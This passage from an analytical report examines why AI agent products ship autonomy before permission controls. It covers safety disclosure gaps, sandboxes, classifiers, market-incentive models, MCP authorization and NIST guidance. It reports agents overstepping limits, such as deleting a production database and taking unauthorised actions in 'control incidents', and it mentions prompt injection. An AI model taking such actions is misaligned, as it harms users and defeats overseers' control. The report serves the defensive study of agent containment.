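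Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total, and another annotator reviewed each entry. They relied on public information as of 31 December 2025 and ran no tests. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry. About 23% replied, but only 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
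| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Published results on tests of the agent's or model's abilities | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about outside safety testing | 23 |

A system card describes an AI system's abilities, tests and risks. Many companies publish one for a model but not for the products they build on it. Testing the model alone can't show whether the permission system works, because that system is part of the product. The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

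Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The share of entries without public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one.

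### Missing documents and missing controls

These counts cover only what companies have published. The Index uses "None found" when the annotators found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. The figure for sandboxes therefore means that at least 9 of the 30 had one. Some of the other 21 may have had a sandbox that the company didn't describe, perhaps because it saw no reason to or didn't want to help attackers.

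The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Most companies didn't take the chance to point out any controls the researchers had missed. A company may not have replied because its entry was accurate, or because the email never reached anyone who knew the answer.

The totals have also changed between versions. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that 198 of the 1,350 fields had no public information, while the paper gives 227. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between categories.

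Missing documentation is itself a problem. A customer choosing between two agents can't take an undocumented sandbox into account, and a company that never describes a control can remove it without anyone noticing. Companies also seem to publish selectively. Nine of the products had published capability results, but the companies behind them often had no comparable safety results.

The Index is now nearly a year old. The version that Staufer and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026 kept the December cutoff, and the AI Agent Index website still had the 2025 edition that month. Every classifier in the table of twelve products came out after the cutoff, as did the sandboxes in OpenClaw and Copilot CLI. A 2026 edition would probably list more controls, at least among coding tools.

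### Business platforms leave the controls to customers

A business platform lets a company build its own agents, often by connecting boxes on a screen. Suppose a hotel wants an agent to handle refund requests. An employee chooses a template, connects the booking database, and sets the agent to start whenever a refund email arrives. The employee also decides whether a person must approve each refund. After that, the agent may handle every email with nobody watching.

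Staufer and colleagues place the design stage at autonomy levels 1 and 2, where a person does most of the work with some help. Once deployed, the agents often operate at levels 3 to 5. For 6 of the 13 platforms, the researchers documented agents that respond to events without any human involvement in the task.

The platforms' controls are mostly optional. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI (in AgentKit) offer guardrail modules that customers can add, but publish little about protections that are always on. Seven of the 13 platforms have documentation for setting up guardrails but none for a sandbox. To stop one agent, customers on some platforms must stop all their agents or withdraw the whole deployment.

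HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. They work mainly with the customer's own databases and internal tools, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere. HubSpot reports an outside security test, but not its method or results.

A reasonable argument for leaving these choices to customers is that HubSpot can't know which of a customer's records are sensitive or how large a refund needs a manager's approval. But the customer can't inspect the model or easily predict how it will fail, so neither side has all the information it needs to set the controls well.

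Control lag is hard to apply here. A platform that released its approval step on the first day has a lag of zero, even if half its customers have turned the step off. Measuring the gap would require data on the settings customers use, which the Index doesn't have.

### Evidence from source code

The closest thing to a 2026 update is the study by Barbaste and colleagues, who examined the code of eleven coding and personal agents in July 2026. Reading code avoids some problems with public documents, because a control should be visible in the code even if nobody has advertised it. They did not test whether the controls work, and their copy of Claude Code was from March.

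According to the study, five of the eleven products had no sandbox: Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Pi and OpenClaw. The other six had one in some form, although Claude Code's was optional and Hermes had none for commands that run directly on the user's computer. Only Codex and Gemini CLI had their own sandboxes for all three major operating systems.

Even when a product's source code is available, it can be unclear how to list its controls. The study lists OpenClaw's sandbox as "None", but OpenClaw had documented an optional one in January. The entry is accurate only for users who keep the default settings.

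Some of these developers left out a sandbox on purpose. Pi leaves isolation to optional extensions because, according to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Hermes, one of the largest programs in the study, relies mainly on other checks. It blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole disk, even in bypass mode. OpenCode, the most popular dedicated coding agent on GitHub by stars, allows most actions inside the project without asking.

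Barbaste and colleagues also compared eight of the agents with their April versions and found that some of the written instructions to the models had become looser. In April, every set of instructions that mentioned version control prohibited the agent from making commits on its own. By July, Mistral Vibe had replaced its ban with directions for making commits, and OpenAI had dropped the rule from its newest instructions for Codex. None of the eleven allowed an agent to publish commits to a shared repository on its own.

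## Why companies might release autonomy before controls

GitHub released Copilot CLI without a sandbox even though a rival already had one. Security researchers noticed a similar pattern in ordinary software long before AI agents existed. Their usual explanation is that a company gains a lot by releasing a product early and loses little if the product turns out to be unsafe.

### The reward for shipping early

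Ross Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecure software is due at least as much to bad incentives as to bad engineering. In many software markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more to make than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to produce one dominant company, so entering quickly is a big advantage. Anderson concludes that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is often perfectly rational.

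Security can also make a product less attractive. Operating system makers need outside developers to write programs, and strict access controls make that work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little security. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes a later stage, when a company that has captured its market adds excessive security to lock in its customers.

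Only part of this argument applies to AI agents. A coding agent doesn't become much more useful to one developer because others use it, and its maker pays for computing power every time it runs. Switching costs may matter more, at least for businesses. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes how Garner Health, a healthcare technology company with 550 employees, built a standard software development process around Claude Code's auto mode. Moving that process to Codex would presumably take substantial work, which gives an advantage to the agent a company adopts first.

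### Buyers who can't judge safety

A buyer can see within an hour how often an agent interrupts to ask for permission, but not how likely it is to delete a database. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they won't pay extra for good cars, and owners of good cars can stop selling them.

Suppose that used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should find a buyer. But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2. To a buyer, it is worth only three-quarters of the price:

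*1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p*

Nobody buys at any price, although every owner could have made a profitable sale to a buyer who knew the car's quality.

The software market hasn't collapsed, but Anderson and Moore think it suffers from a milder form of the problem. Buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors then have little reason to invest in it. Often, even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is.

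Staufer and colleagues found that most developers publish little about safety, so buyers can't easily tell how safe an agent is. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect cheap, unaudited agents to crowd out carefully checked ones for this reason. The buyer may even be another agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of a planning agent that hands part of a contract review to an agent from a public directory. The second agent advertises the right skill but runs on a cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose and mixes up the parties to the contract.

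Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose in a market where some AI systems are lemons, or low-quality products. Participants worked through three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, they used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

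Showing each system's accuracy score helped people avoid low-quality systems, even though the score left out another part of quality. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of low-quality systems, but it shrank when they dominated the market. Even people with full information handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

The experiment measured accuracy, not the risk of harm, so it only suggests how people would choose between agents. But it gives some reason to think one simple published number, such as the share of dangerous actions that a classifier misses, could help buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such numbers, but Cursor hasn't. Erlei and colleagues note that, in theory, good sellers reveal their quality and buyers then assume the worst of those who don't. In practice, sellers often choose which facts to reveal.

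### Harm that falls on other people

A company may also neglect safety because somebody else pays for the accidents. Anderson compares cash machine fraud in different countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who could almost never meet it, so the banks grew careless. They suffered much more fraud than American banks despite spending more on security.

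Some harm falls on people who aren't customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer from attack, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. An agent can harm a customer, as in the loss of PocketOS's database, but one that sends a confidential email to the wrong address may hurt somebody who never chose to use it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) adds that one firm's agents can impose costs on other firms.

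Catalini and colleagues model businesses that decide how much to spend on checking their agents' work. Each business keeps adding checks until the next one costs as much as it saves the business:

*cost of one more check = share of harm the business bears × harm the check prevents*

In the model, a business checks its agents' actions as much as society would want only if it bears all the harm they cause. It checks too little if it bears only part of the harm, and not at all if it bears none. The model also implies that businesses will check well-behaved agents less, because each unchecked action does less damage on average.

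*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a partly opposing conclusion. Tsoy analyses a theoretical market in which several firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots, build on one company's AI model. In this market, competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, since it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work.

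Competition increases safety in Tsoy's model partly because the firms bear the losses from their own accidents. The model leaves out catastrophes and assumes that safety work never makes the product less useful, though permission prompts and sandboxes often do. It shows that competition can push firms towards more safety under the right conditions, but because of these limitations it doesn't refute the critics.

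### A toy game with two firms

In a toy game with invented numbers, whether a firm gains by releasing early depends on how much of the resulting harm it bears. Two firms are each developing an agent that can run commands without asking. Each can ship it now or wait until it has built a sandbox. If both ship now or both wait, they earn 50 each. If only one ships now, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each firm that ships early causes harm of 40 and bears a share *s* of it, through refunds, lost customers or lawsuits.

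Shipping early brings in an extra 30 whatever the other firm does: 80 instead of 50 if the rival waits, or 50 instead of 20 if the rival ships. It costs the firm 40*s*. Shipping early therefore pays when:

*40s < 30*

If each firm bears a quarter of the harm (*s* = 0.25), shipping early costs it 10. The table gives firm A's earnings first and firm B's second.

| | B waits | B ships now |
|---|---|---|
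| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A ships now** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

Both firms ship and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. Neither can do better by waiting alone. Together they cause 80 in harm, and other people bear 60 of it.

The outcome changes at *s* = 0.75. At that share, a firm loses as much as it gains by shipping early, and above it both firms wait. A law that made firms bear more of the harm could therefore change the result without banning anything.

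The game ignores the benefit to users of getting a useful agent sooner, and this omission biases it towards waiting. It also gives each firm only two options, while real companies have others. Cursor, for example, released automatic execution as an optional setting and kept manual approval as the default.

### More rivals and repeated releases

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.

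The model has three main quantities: the number of teams (*n*), how strongly each team dislikes losing (*e*, from 0 to 1), and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking (*μ*). If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is:

*risk = 1 − μ / (e × n)*

or zero if that number is negative. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the risk falls to zero for two teams and 60% for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies also shifts effort towards speed.

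Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of the safety research, it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. When this danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, self-interest is enough to hold them back. In between, either outcome is possible. Transparency makes restraint easier, because a firm that hides its progress can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

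The two results differ mainly because the teams in the older model choose once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to each other. Agent products are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, since companies constantly release new versions and can copy one another. But most agent accidents, such as a deleted inbox, pose little danger to the firms because they don't threaten the whole industry's profits. Fudenberg and Koh expect firms to race when that danger is low.

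Repeating the toy game gives a similar result. Suppose each firm waits until the other ships early, then ships early in every later round. At *s* = 0.25, a firm that ships early first earns 70 in that round and 40 in each later one, compared with 50 a round if both keep waiting. Restraint can last if the firms value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. If they bear none of the harm, restraint can't last, because both shipping early is no worse for them than both waiting.

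*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Making firms liable raises the cost of unsafe deployment, much as a higher *s* does in the toy game. These models all involve an enormous prize or a shared disaster, so they are better evidence about the race to build advanced AI than about why a code editor lacks a sandbox.

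### Controls that help sell autonomy

So far, the toy game has treated a control purely as a delay. Some companies instead treat controls as part of what makes autonomy worth buying. To represent this view, suppose that the sandbox adds a value *v* to the earnings of the firm that waits for it. Shipping early now pays only when:

*40s + v < 30*

At *s* = 0.25, both firms wait if *v* is more than 20. If *v* is more than 30, they wait even if they bear none of the harm. On this view, a company may build a control even if it doesn't care about accidents, as long as customers will pay for what the control lets them do.

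Auto mode is the best-documented example. In August 2026, Anthropic presented it as a way to let Claude work autonomously for longer and to catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic reported that, among Team and Enterprise customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default.

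The 25% figure compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't, so it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Developers who already submitted a lot of code had the most to gain from fewer prompts and were probably more likely to turn auto mode on. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. A better test would have given auto mode to a random half of the developers at several companies.

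On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging users on individual and Team plans for the classifier's extra computation, and it planned to do the same for other customers. This fits the idea that the control earns back its cost by making Claude Code more attractive. It also fits the lemons theory, because buyers who can't judge a safety feature won't want to pay extra for it. Anthropic may also have thought it awkward to charge for something it was about to turn on by default.

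Nuro, a customer that develops self-driving technology, considered bypass mode too great a security and legal risk, but its engineers hated approving prompts. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, told Vorwerck about starting an agent in auto mode at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. The control in auto mode let Nuro use a kind of autonomy it had ruled out.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk of prompt injection, but still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so they aren't a fair sample, but their reasons are plausible and they were open about the limits they kept.

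Business buyers may value controls more than individuals do, since they have security teams that can ask questions before a purchase. Anthropic says that enterprises often ask how to secure the connections between agents and outside services. But business buyers don't always favour the tightest boundary. Security teams assessing Claude Cowork objected that its virtual machine shut out their monitoring software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, though it acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

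A control can also have negative value, because security that gets in the way makes the product worse, as Anderson argued about Windows. Some Cursor users wanted to turn off the sandbox because it made their tasks fail. If *v* is −10 in the toy game, both firms ship early even at *s* = 0.75, because 40*s* + *v* is only 20.

But even a valuable control gives a company little reason to wait if the company can add it later. Suppose a sandbox is worth 50 to a firm that waits, and a firm that ships early can still get 40 of that by adding one afterwards. Waiting then gains only 10. At *s* = 0.25, 40*s* + *v* is 20, and both firms ship. The view that controls help sell autonomy therefore better explains why Anthropic and Cursor built sandboxes than why they should have had them at launch. Codex is the clearest case of a company getting the value of a sandbox from the first day.

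### Three explanations compared

The gap between autonomy and permission controls could have causes other than competition. Users may want fewer interruptions, or companies may need to watch people use a product before they know which controls it needs.

In the toy game, the 30 that a firm gains by shipping first comes from competition. User demand affects *v*, which is positive if the control removes prompts and negative if it adds obstacles. Learning affects how much harm a firm expects, and a firm that expects harm of 10 instead of 40 will ship early even if it must pay for all of it.

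The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Product with no commercial rivals | Control that reduces prompts | Risk that was already well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Little or no gap | Rivals copy it quickly | A gap can still appear |
| User demand | A gap can still appear | Companies release it early | A gap can still appear if the control interrupts people |
| Learning from use | A gap can still appear | No clear prediction | Little or no gap |

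Competition does not easily explain why OpenClaw had a gap between autonomy and permission controls, since nobody was selling it. Without a rival, the 30 in the toy game disappears, and a developer skips the control only if the annoyance to users outweighs the developer's own share of the harm. That condition fits a free project for enthusiasts fairly well.

Competition did much more to spread classifier approval than sandboxes. Codex and Cursor adopted classifier approval soon after Claude Code did. The companies may have copied each other or worked on the same problem at the same time, but either way, controls seem able to spread quickly among competitors.

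There is plenty of evidence that users want more autonomy. In the forum thread *True YOLO Mode* (2026), an Antigravity user complained that the product still asked for approval of every command, even on its most permissive settings. The user asked for a full bypass mode and cited Claude Code's as a precedent. Google replied that it would file a feature request. The post had only two likes, so it doesn't show that many people agreed, but it does show that users can cite one company's bypass mode when asking another company for one.

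Anthropic's usage data are a better guide to how common the demand is. In June 2026, almost half of command-line users had a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Zhou had begun building a substitute at Nuro. The prototype sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90%, and passed sensitive ones to a person.

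Demand explains why companies released bypass modes better than it explains why they hadn't yet released sandboxes. Claude Code's sandbox greatly reduced permission prompts, so users who hated prompts would probably have welcomed it much earlier. Zhou's prototype also suggests that a basic classifier wasn't very hard to build, although building one that works reliably for millions of people takes much more work.

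**Learning from use** fits Anthropic's history. The company noticed approval fatigue only after people had started using Claude Code, and it says it arrived at each of its containment designs gradually. Anthropic also fixed flaws that it had missed and outsiders reported.

Even if Anthropic needed two months to recognise approval fatigue, it took almost six more to release the sandbox. Other causes, including the work of building the sandbox, must explain that part of the delay. Learning is an even weaker explanation for Replit's shared database, because the fix was already standard practice.

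Familiarity can also make a company more willing to accept risk. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It attributes the change to better safeguards and to the growing benefits it would give up by not using capable agents. The change could be a sensible response to a year of experience or a gradual relaxation that looks sensible until something goes wrong, and Anthropic's statement isn't enough to tell which.

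### Direct evidence of rivalry

The claim that competition leads companies to release autonomy before controls still rests mostly on inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research by an international group of experts, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a particular company skipped a particular control.

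Executives' statements offer some support. Fudenberg and Koh cite a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon backed it. Companies that would rather all wait but won't wait alone, as in the toy game, have reason to ask everyone to slow down. Critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies from competitors. Either way, the executives were talking about the most advanced models, not permission prompts or sandboxes.

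Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default included the Trajectory Labs comparison with Codex. This is competition on safety rather than speed, and it became possible once there was a number to compare. However, a company is more likely to publish a comparison in which it does better.

Companies do sometimes hold back. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could do too much damage. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that high risk encourages restraint. There are no reports of a company withholding a coding agent because it lacked a sandbox.

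Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also the easiest to read too much into. For example, either rivalry or better test results could explain why Anthropic released its Chrome extension more widely soon after Atlas came out. A securities filing that listed competition as a risk would show that a company worried about rivals, but it wouldn't connect that worry to a missing control. Planning documents or testimony from the people who set a launch date would be much more informative, particularly if they showed that a control was nearly ready and the company chose not to wait for it.

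## Common standards for agent permissions

In the two-firm game, each company releases its agent early because it would lose customers if it waited and its rival didn't. A common standard could remove that risk. If every coding agent had to launch with its sandbox switched on, no company would lose sales to a rival that launched without one. But a voluntary standard changes little unless buyers, insurers or courts penalize companies that ignore it, because those companies otherwise still gain customers.

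### What a certificate could do for buyers

A certificate tells buyers that a product meets a standard. In Akerlof's used-car example, where quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, nobody buys at any price because buyers can't tell the cars apart. Suppose an inspector certifies every car with a quality of at least 1 and reveals nothing else. At a price of 2, every owner of a certified car will sell, and those cars have an average quality of 1.5. Buyers value them at one and a half times that:

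*1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25*

This is more than the price, so all the certified cars sell. The uncertified ones still don't, but even a crude pass mark restores trade in half the market.

A pass mark that is too low does much less. If the certificate requires a quality of at least *t*, then at a price *p* the certified cars on offer range from *t* to *p*, and buyers value the average one at 0.75(*t* + *p*). They will buy only if:

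*0.75(t + p) ≥ p, which means p ≤ 3t*

With a pass mark of 0.2, the price can't go above 0.6, and the owners of all the better cars drop out. Similarly, a certificate that required only an optional sandbox would give OpenAI no credit for turning Codex's sandbox on by default.

Agents would also need a common test. The miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI have published come from different kinds of cases, so buyers can't tell whose classifier is better. If both companies tested their classifiers on the same cases and published the results, buyers could compare the two.

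The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), submitted to the US standards agency NIST, proposes that agents be required to hold a behavioural safety certificate before they act in sensitive settings, and that insurers use the certificate in deciding whom to cover. Involving insurers is sensible because they pay for accidents and so have a reason to want accurate certificates, whereas a certifier that depends on fees from the companies it inspects may prefer to pass them. A certificate would also have to cover a particular version of a product, because products can change quickly. For example, OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results on the old one.

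### How a standard could make things worse

A standard that requires a specific control can prevent companies from replacing it with a better one. In the spring of 2025, the obvious rule for coding agents would have been to require a person to approve every command. In Anthropic's later experiment, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but a company following the 2025 rule would have had to keep human approval. A standard can partly avoid this problem by specifying a result, such as "commands can't write outside the folders the user chose", and letting each company decide how to achieve it.

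A standard can also favour large firms, because a small company spreads the cost of compliance over fewer customers. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 comments that companies, researchers and trade groups sent to NIST. Only one, from the trade group ACT, directly raised the danger that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small developers.

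Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a few firms will capture the process, because the comments came from many kinds of business and no single kind is concentrated enough to dominate. They worry more that NIST will choose one company's design, which every other company must then build around. For example, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to prefer virtual machines to containers, because containers share the core of the computer's operating system. Virtual machines are more secure for that reason, but a rule requiring them would exclude NemoClaw's container and probably the lighter sandboxes in Codex and Cursor.

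These problems remain even if the standard is voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their requirements. That would give a voluntary standard more influence over careless companies, but also make a badly chosen standard harder to avoid.

### How the Model Context Protocol handles permission

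The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest thing agents have to a common standard. Anthropic created it so developers could connect agents to tools without writing separate code for each combination. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times the number at the start of the year.

In the March 2025 specification, MCP has three parts (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The host is the product the person uses, such as Claude Code. It runs one or more clients, and each client connects to a server, a program that gives access to a tool such as a database or an email account.

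MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a widely used system that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. If a user wants an agent to read their email, it works roughly like this:

1. **The client finds out where the user should log in.** Since June 2025 this has been a separate authorization server. As Parecki (2025) explains, MCP servers no longer have to check users' identities or issue access themselves.
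2. **The user logs in and approves certain permissions,** such as reading mail.
3. **The authorization server issues an access token,** a digital pass that the client attaches to its requests. The June 2025 revision from Model Context Protocol requires clients to state which server each token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token meant for another.
4. **The email server checks the token** and refuses anything it doesn't cover.
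5. **If the agent later needs more access, the server can ask for it then.** Model Context Protocol added this step-by-step consent in November 2025.

A token that covered reading but not deleting could have protected Summer Yue's inbox, provided the email service offered those two permissions separately.

The specification has had five versions:

| Version | Authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No common framework |
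| 26 March 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Separate authorization servers; tokens meant for one server |
| 25 November 2025 | Step-by-step consent |
| 28 July 2026 | Stricter checks on the source of authorization responses and the reuse of credentials |

Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the protocol's first authorization framework in the changelog for the second version, which is dated 141 days after the first. That control lag is shorter than the 238 days Claude Code took to add a sandbox. A specification's date can be earlier than its public release, but if the first version was released at any point in November 2024, the lag was at least 116 days.

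If the lag is measured until authorization becomes compulsory, it has lasted more than two years so far, because authorization is still optional under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Products that support it should follow the specification for connections over the web, but not for local connections, where the server runs as a program on the user's computer. Some of this is reasonable, since a server that only reports the weather has nothing to protect. But a local server can have the same access to files as the user, and MCP's authorization rules don't limit that access.

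### What MCP leaves to each product

Authorization determines which accounts and data an agent can reach, but not when the agent must ask before using that access. After a user grants permission to delete mail, one product might show a prompt before each deletion, another might send the request to a classifier, and a third might do neither. All three could comply with MCP, which also doesn't require a sandbox around the agent's other commands.

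The March 2025 version of MCP added labels that describe a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive, which a product can use to decide when to ask for permission. But the tool's developer writes the labels, and a label doesn't stop the tool from doing something else. The companies behind Codex, Claude Code and Cursor can therefore all support MCP and still compete on how rarely their agents ask for permission.

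MCP's later history also shows that a standard can be slow to drop old methods. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) began requiring deprecated features (those scheduled for removal) to stay in the specification for at least twelve months. The same revision deprecated an older way for clients to register with authorization servers but kept it available for servers that don't support the replacement. One connection method deprecated in March 2025 was still in the specification 16 months later.

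The delay gives developers time to update their products without breaking them, which matters for a protocol this widely used. But agent products can change a lot in twelve months. In August 2025, Claude Code had neither a sandbox nor a classifier, and a year later the classifier was on by default for many users. MCP's maintainers have still tightened authorization in every version since the first. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July changes include clearer rules for finding the right authorization server and confirming where its response came from.

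### NIST's questions and drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that companies often follow even when no law requires it. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, with comments due by 9 March. In February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that these efforts aren't binding but could influence what regulators and large buyers expect.

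The comments broadly supported the kinds of control Willison had asked for. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common recommendation combined narrow permissions, sandboxes and monitoring while the agent runs. Several organisations, including Perplexity, wanted at least one fixed rule enforced outside the model. Perplexity's own Comet browser had no documented sandbox or approval step at the end of 2025. Trade associations mostly wanted any guidance to be voluntary.

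Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt Labs told SiliconANGLE that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and that companies must also keep testing agents under attack (*NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The results from Pirch and colleagues support this, since several agents had documented protections that failed in practice.

NIST's most specific early document was a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 February. It proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could identify agents and control their access. The project covers agents inside a company but, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, not outside agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't settle the dispute between Amazon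 and Perplexity.

The paper raises the question of how to apply "least privilege", the principle of giving a program only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. This is a hard problem for any permission standard. An agent asked to fix a failing test may need only the project folder, or it may find that the fault is in a database. With too little access, it fails or keeps asking for more, but if its access is broad enough for every possibility, a mistake can do far more damage. MCP's step-by-step consent is one answer, but it brings back permission prompts and approval fatigue.

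The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

### NIST's principles for agent permissions

NIST drew on those responses in *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 that partly supports the critics' charge. The post describes early uses of agents as "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security" and attributes this to executives who want a return on their AI spending, pressure on businesses to innovate, and people who want automated services. These are mostly pressures on the companies that use agents, so the post is better evidence of customer demand than of a race between the companies that make them. It also gives no figures.

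NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that runs it, instead of logging in with a user's password. Otherwise, a company may be unable to tell whether the agent or the employee took an action. Linking an agent to its user is harder when consumers use agents on other companies' websites, and NIST says this work is still at an early stage.

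NIST also recommends access tokens that expire quickly and allow only particular actions. A narrower token could have prevented the PocketOS accident. For agents on a user's own computer, the post suggests a sandbox or a secured harness.

NIST also warns about approval fatigue. As one alternative to frequent prompts, it mentions a "flight plan", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. It acknowledges that there may be no standard for how often agents should ask for approval, or for what. The products differ most on this point, which is also the one most likely to affect how convenient they feel.

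According to the August post, the next one would cover principles for designing agent identity and authorization. NIST published the follow-up on 27 October as Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). As a blog post, it doesn't require companies to do anything.

### Guidance on rogue agents

In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. It uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use that term for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes the ten practices as voluntary.

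The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The PocketOS accident would probably count, because the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. An email agent that obeyed a prompt injection would not, because the guidance treats the attacker's hidden text as an instruction. The definition covers the overeager agent behavior that Anthropic saw in its own staff's work, but leaves out prompt injection, the main danger for browser agents.

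Its first practice comes closest to a rule about releasing controls before autonomy. Before an incident, organisations should limit the agent's access to what the task needs, restrict its network connections to an allowlist where possible, and build a way to stop it quickly. They should also test these controls before relying on them, assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. After an incident, they should check and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume.

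These practices would address much of the gap between autonomy and permission controls, but the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It says only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, and it doesn't specify default settings for products like Copilot CLI or OpenClaw.

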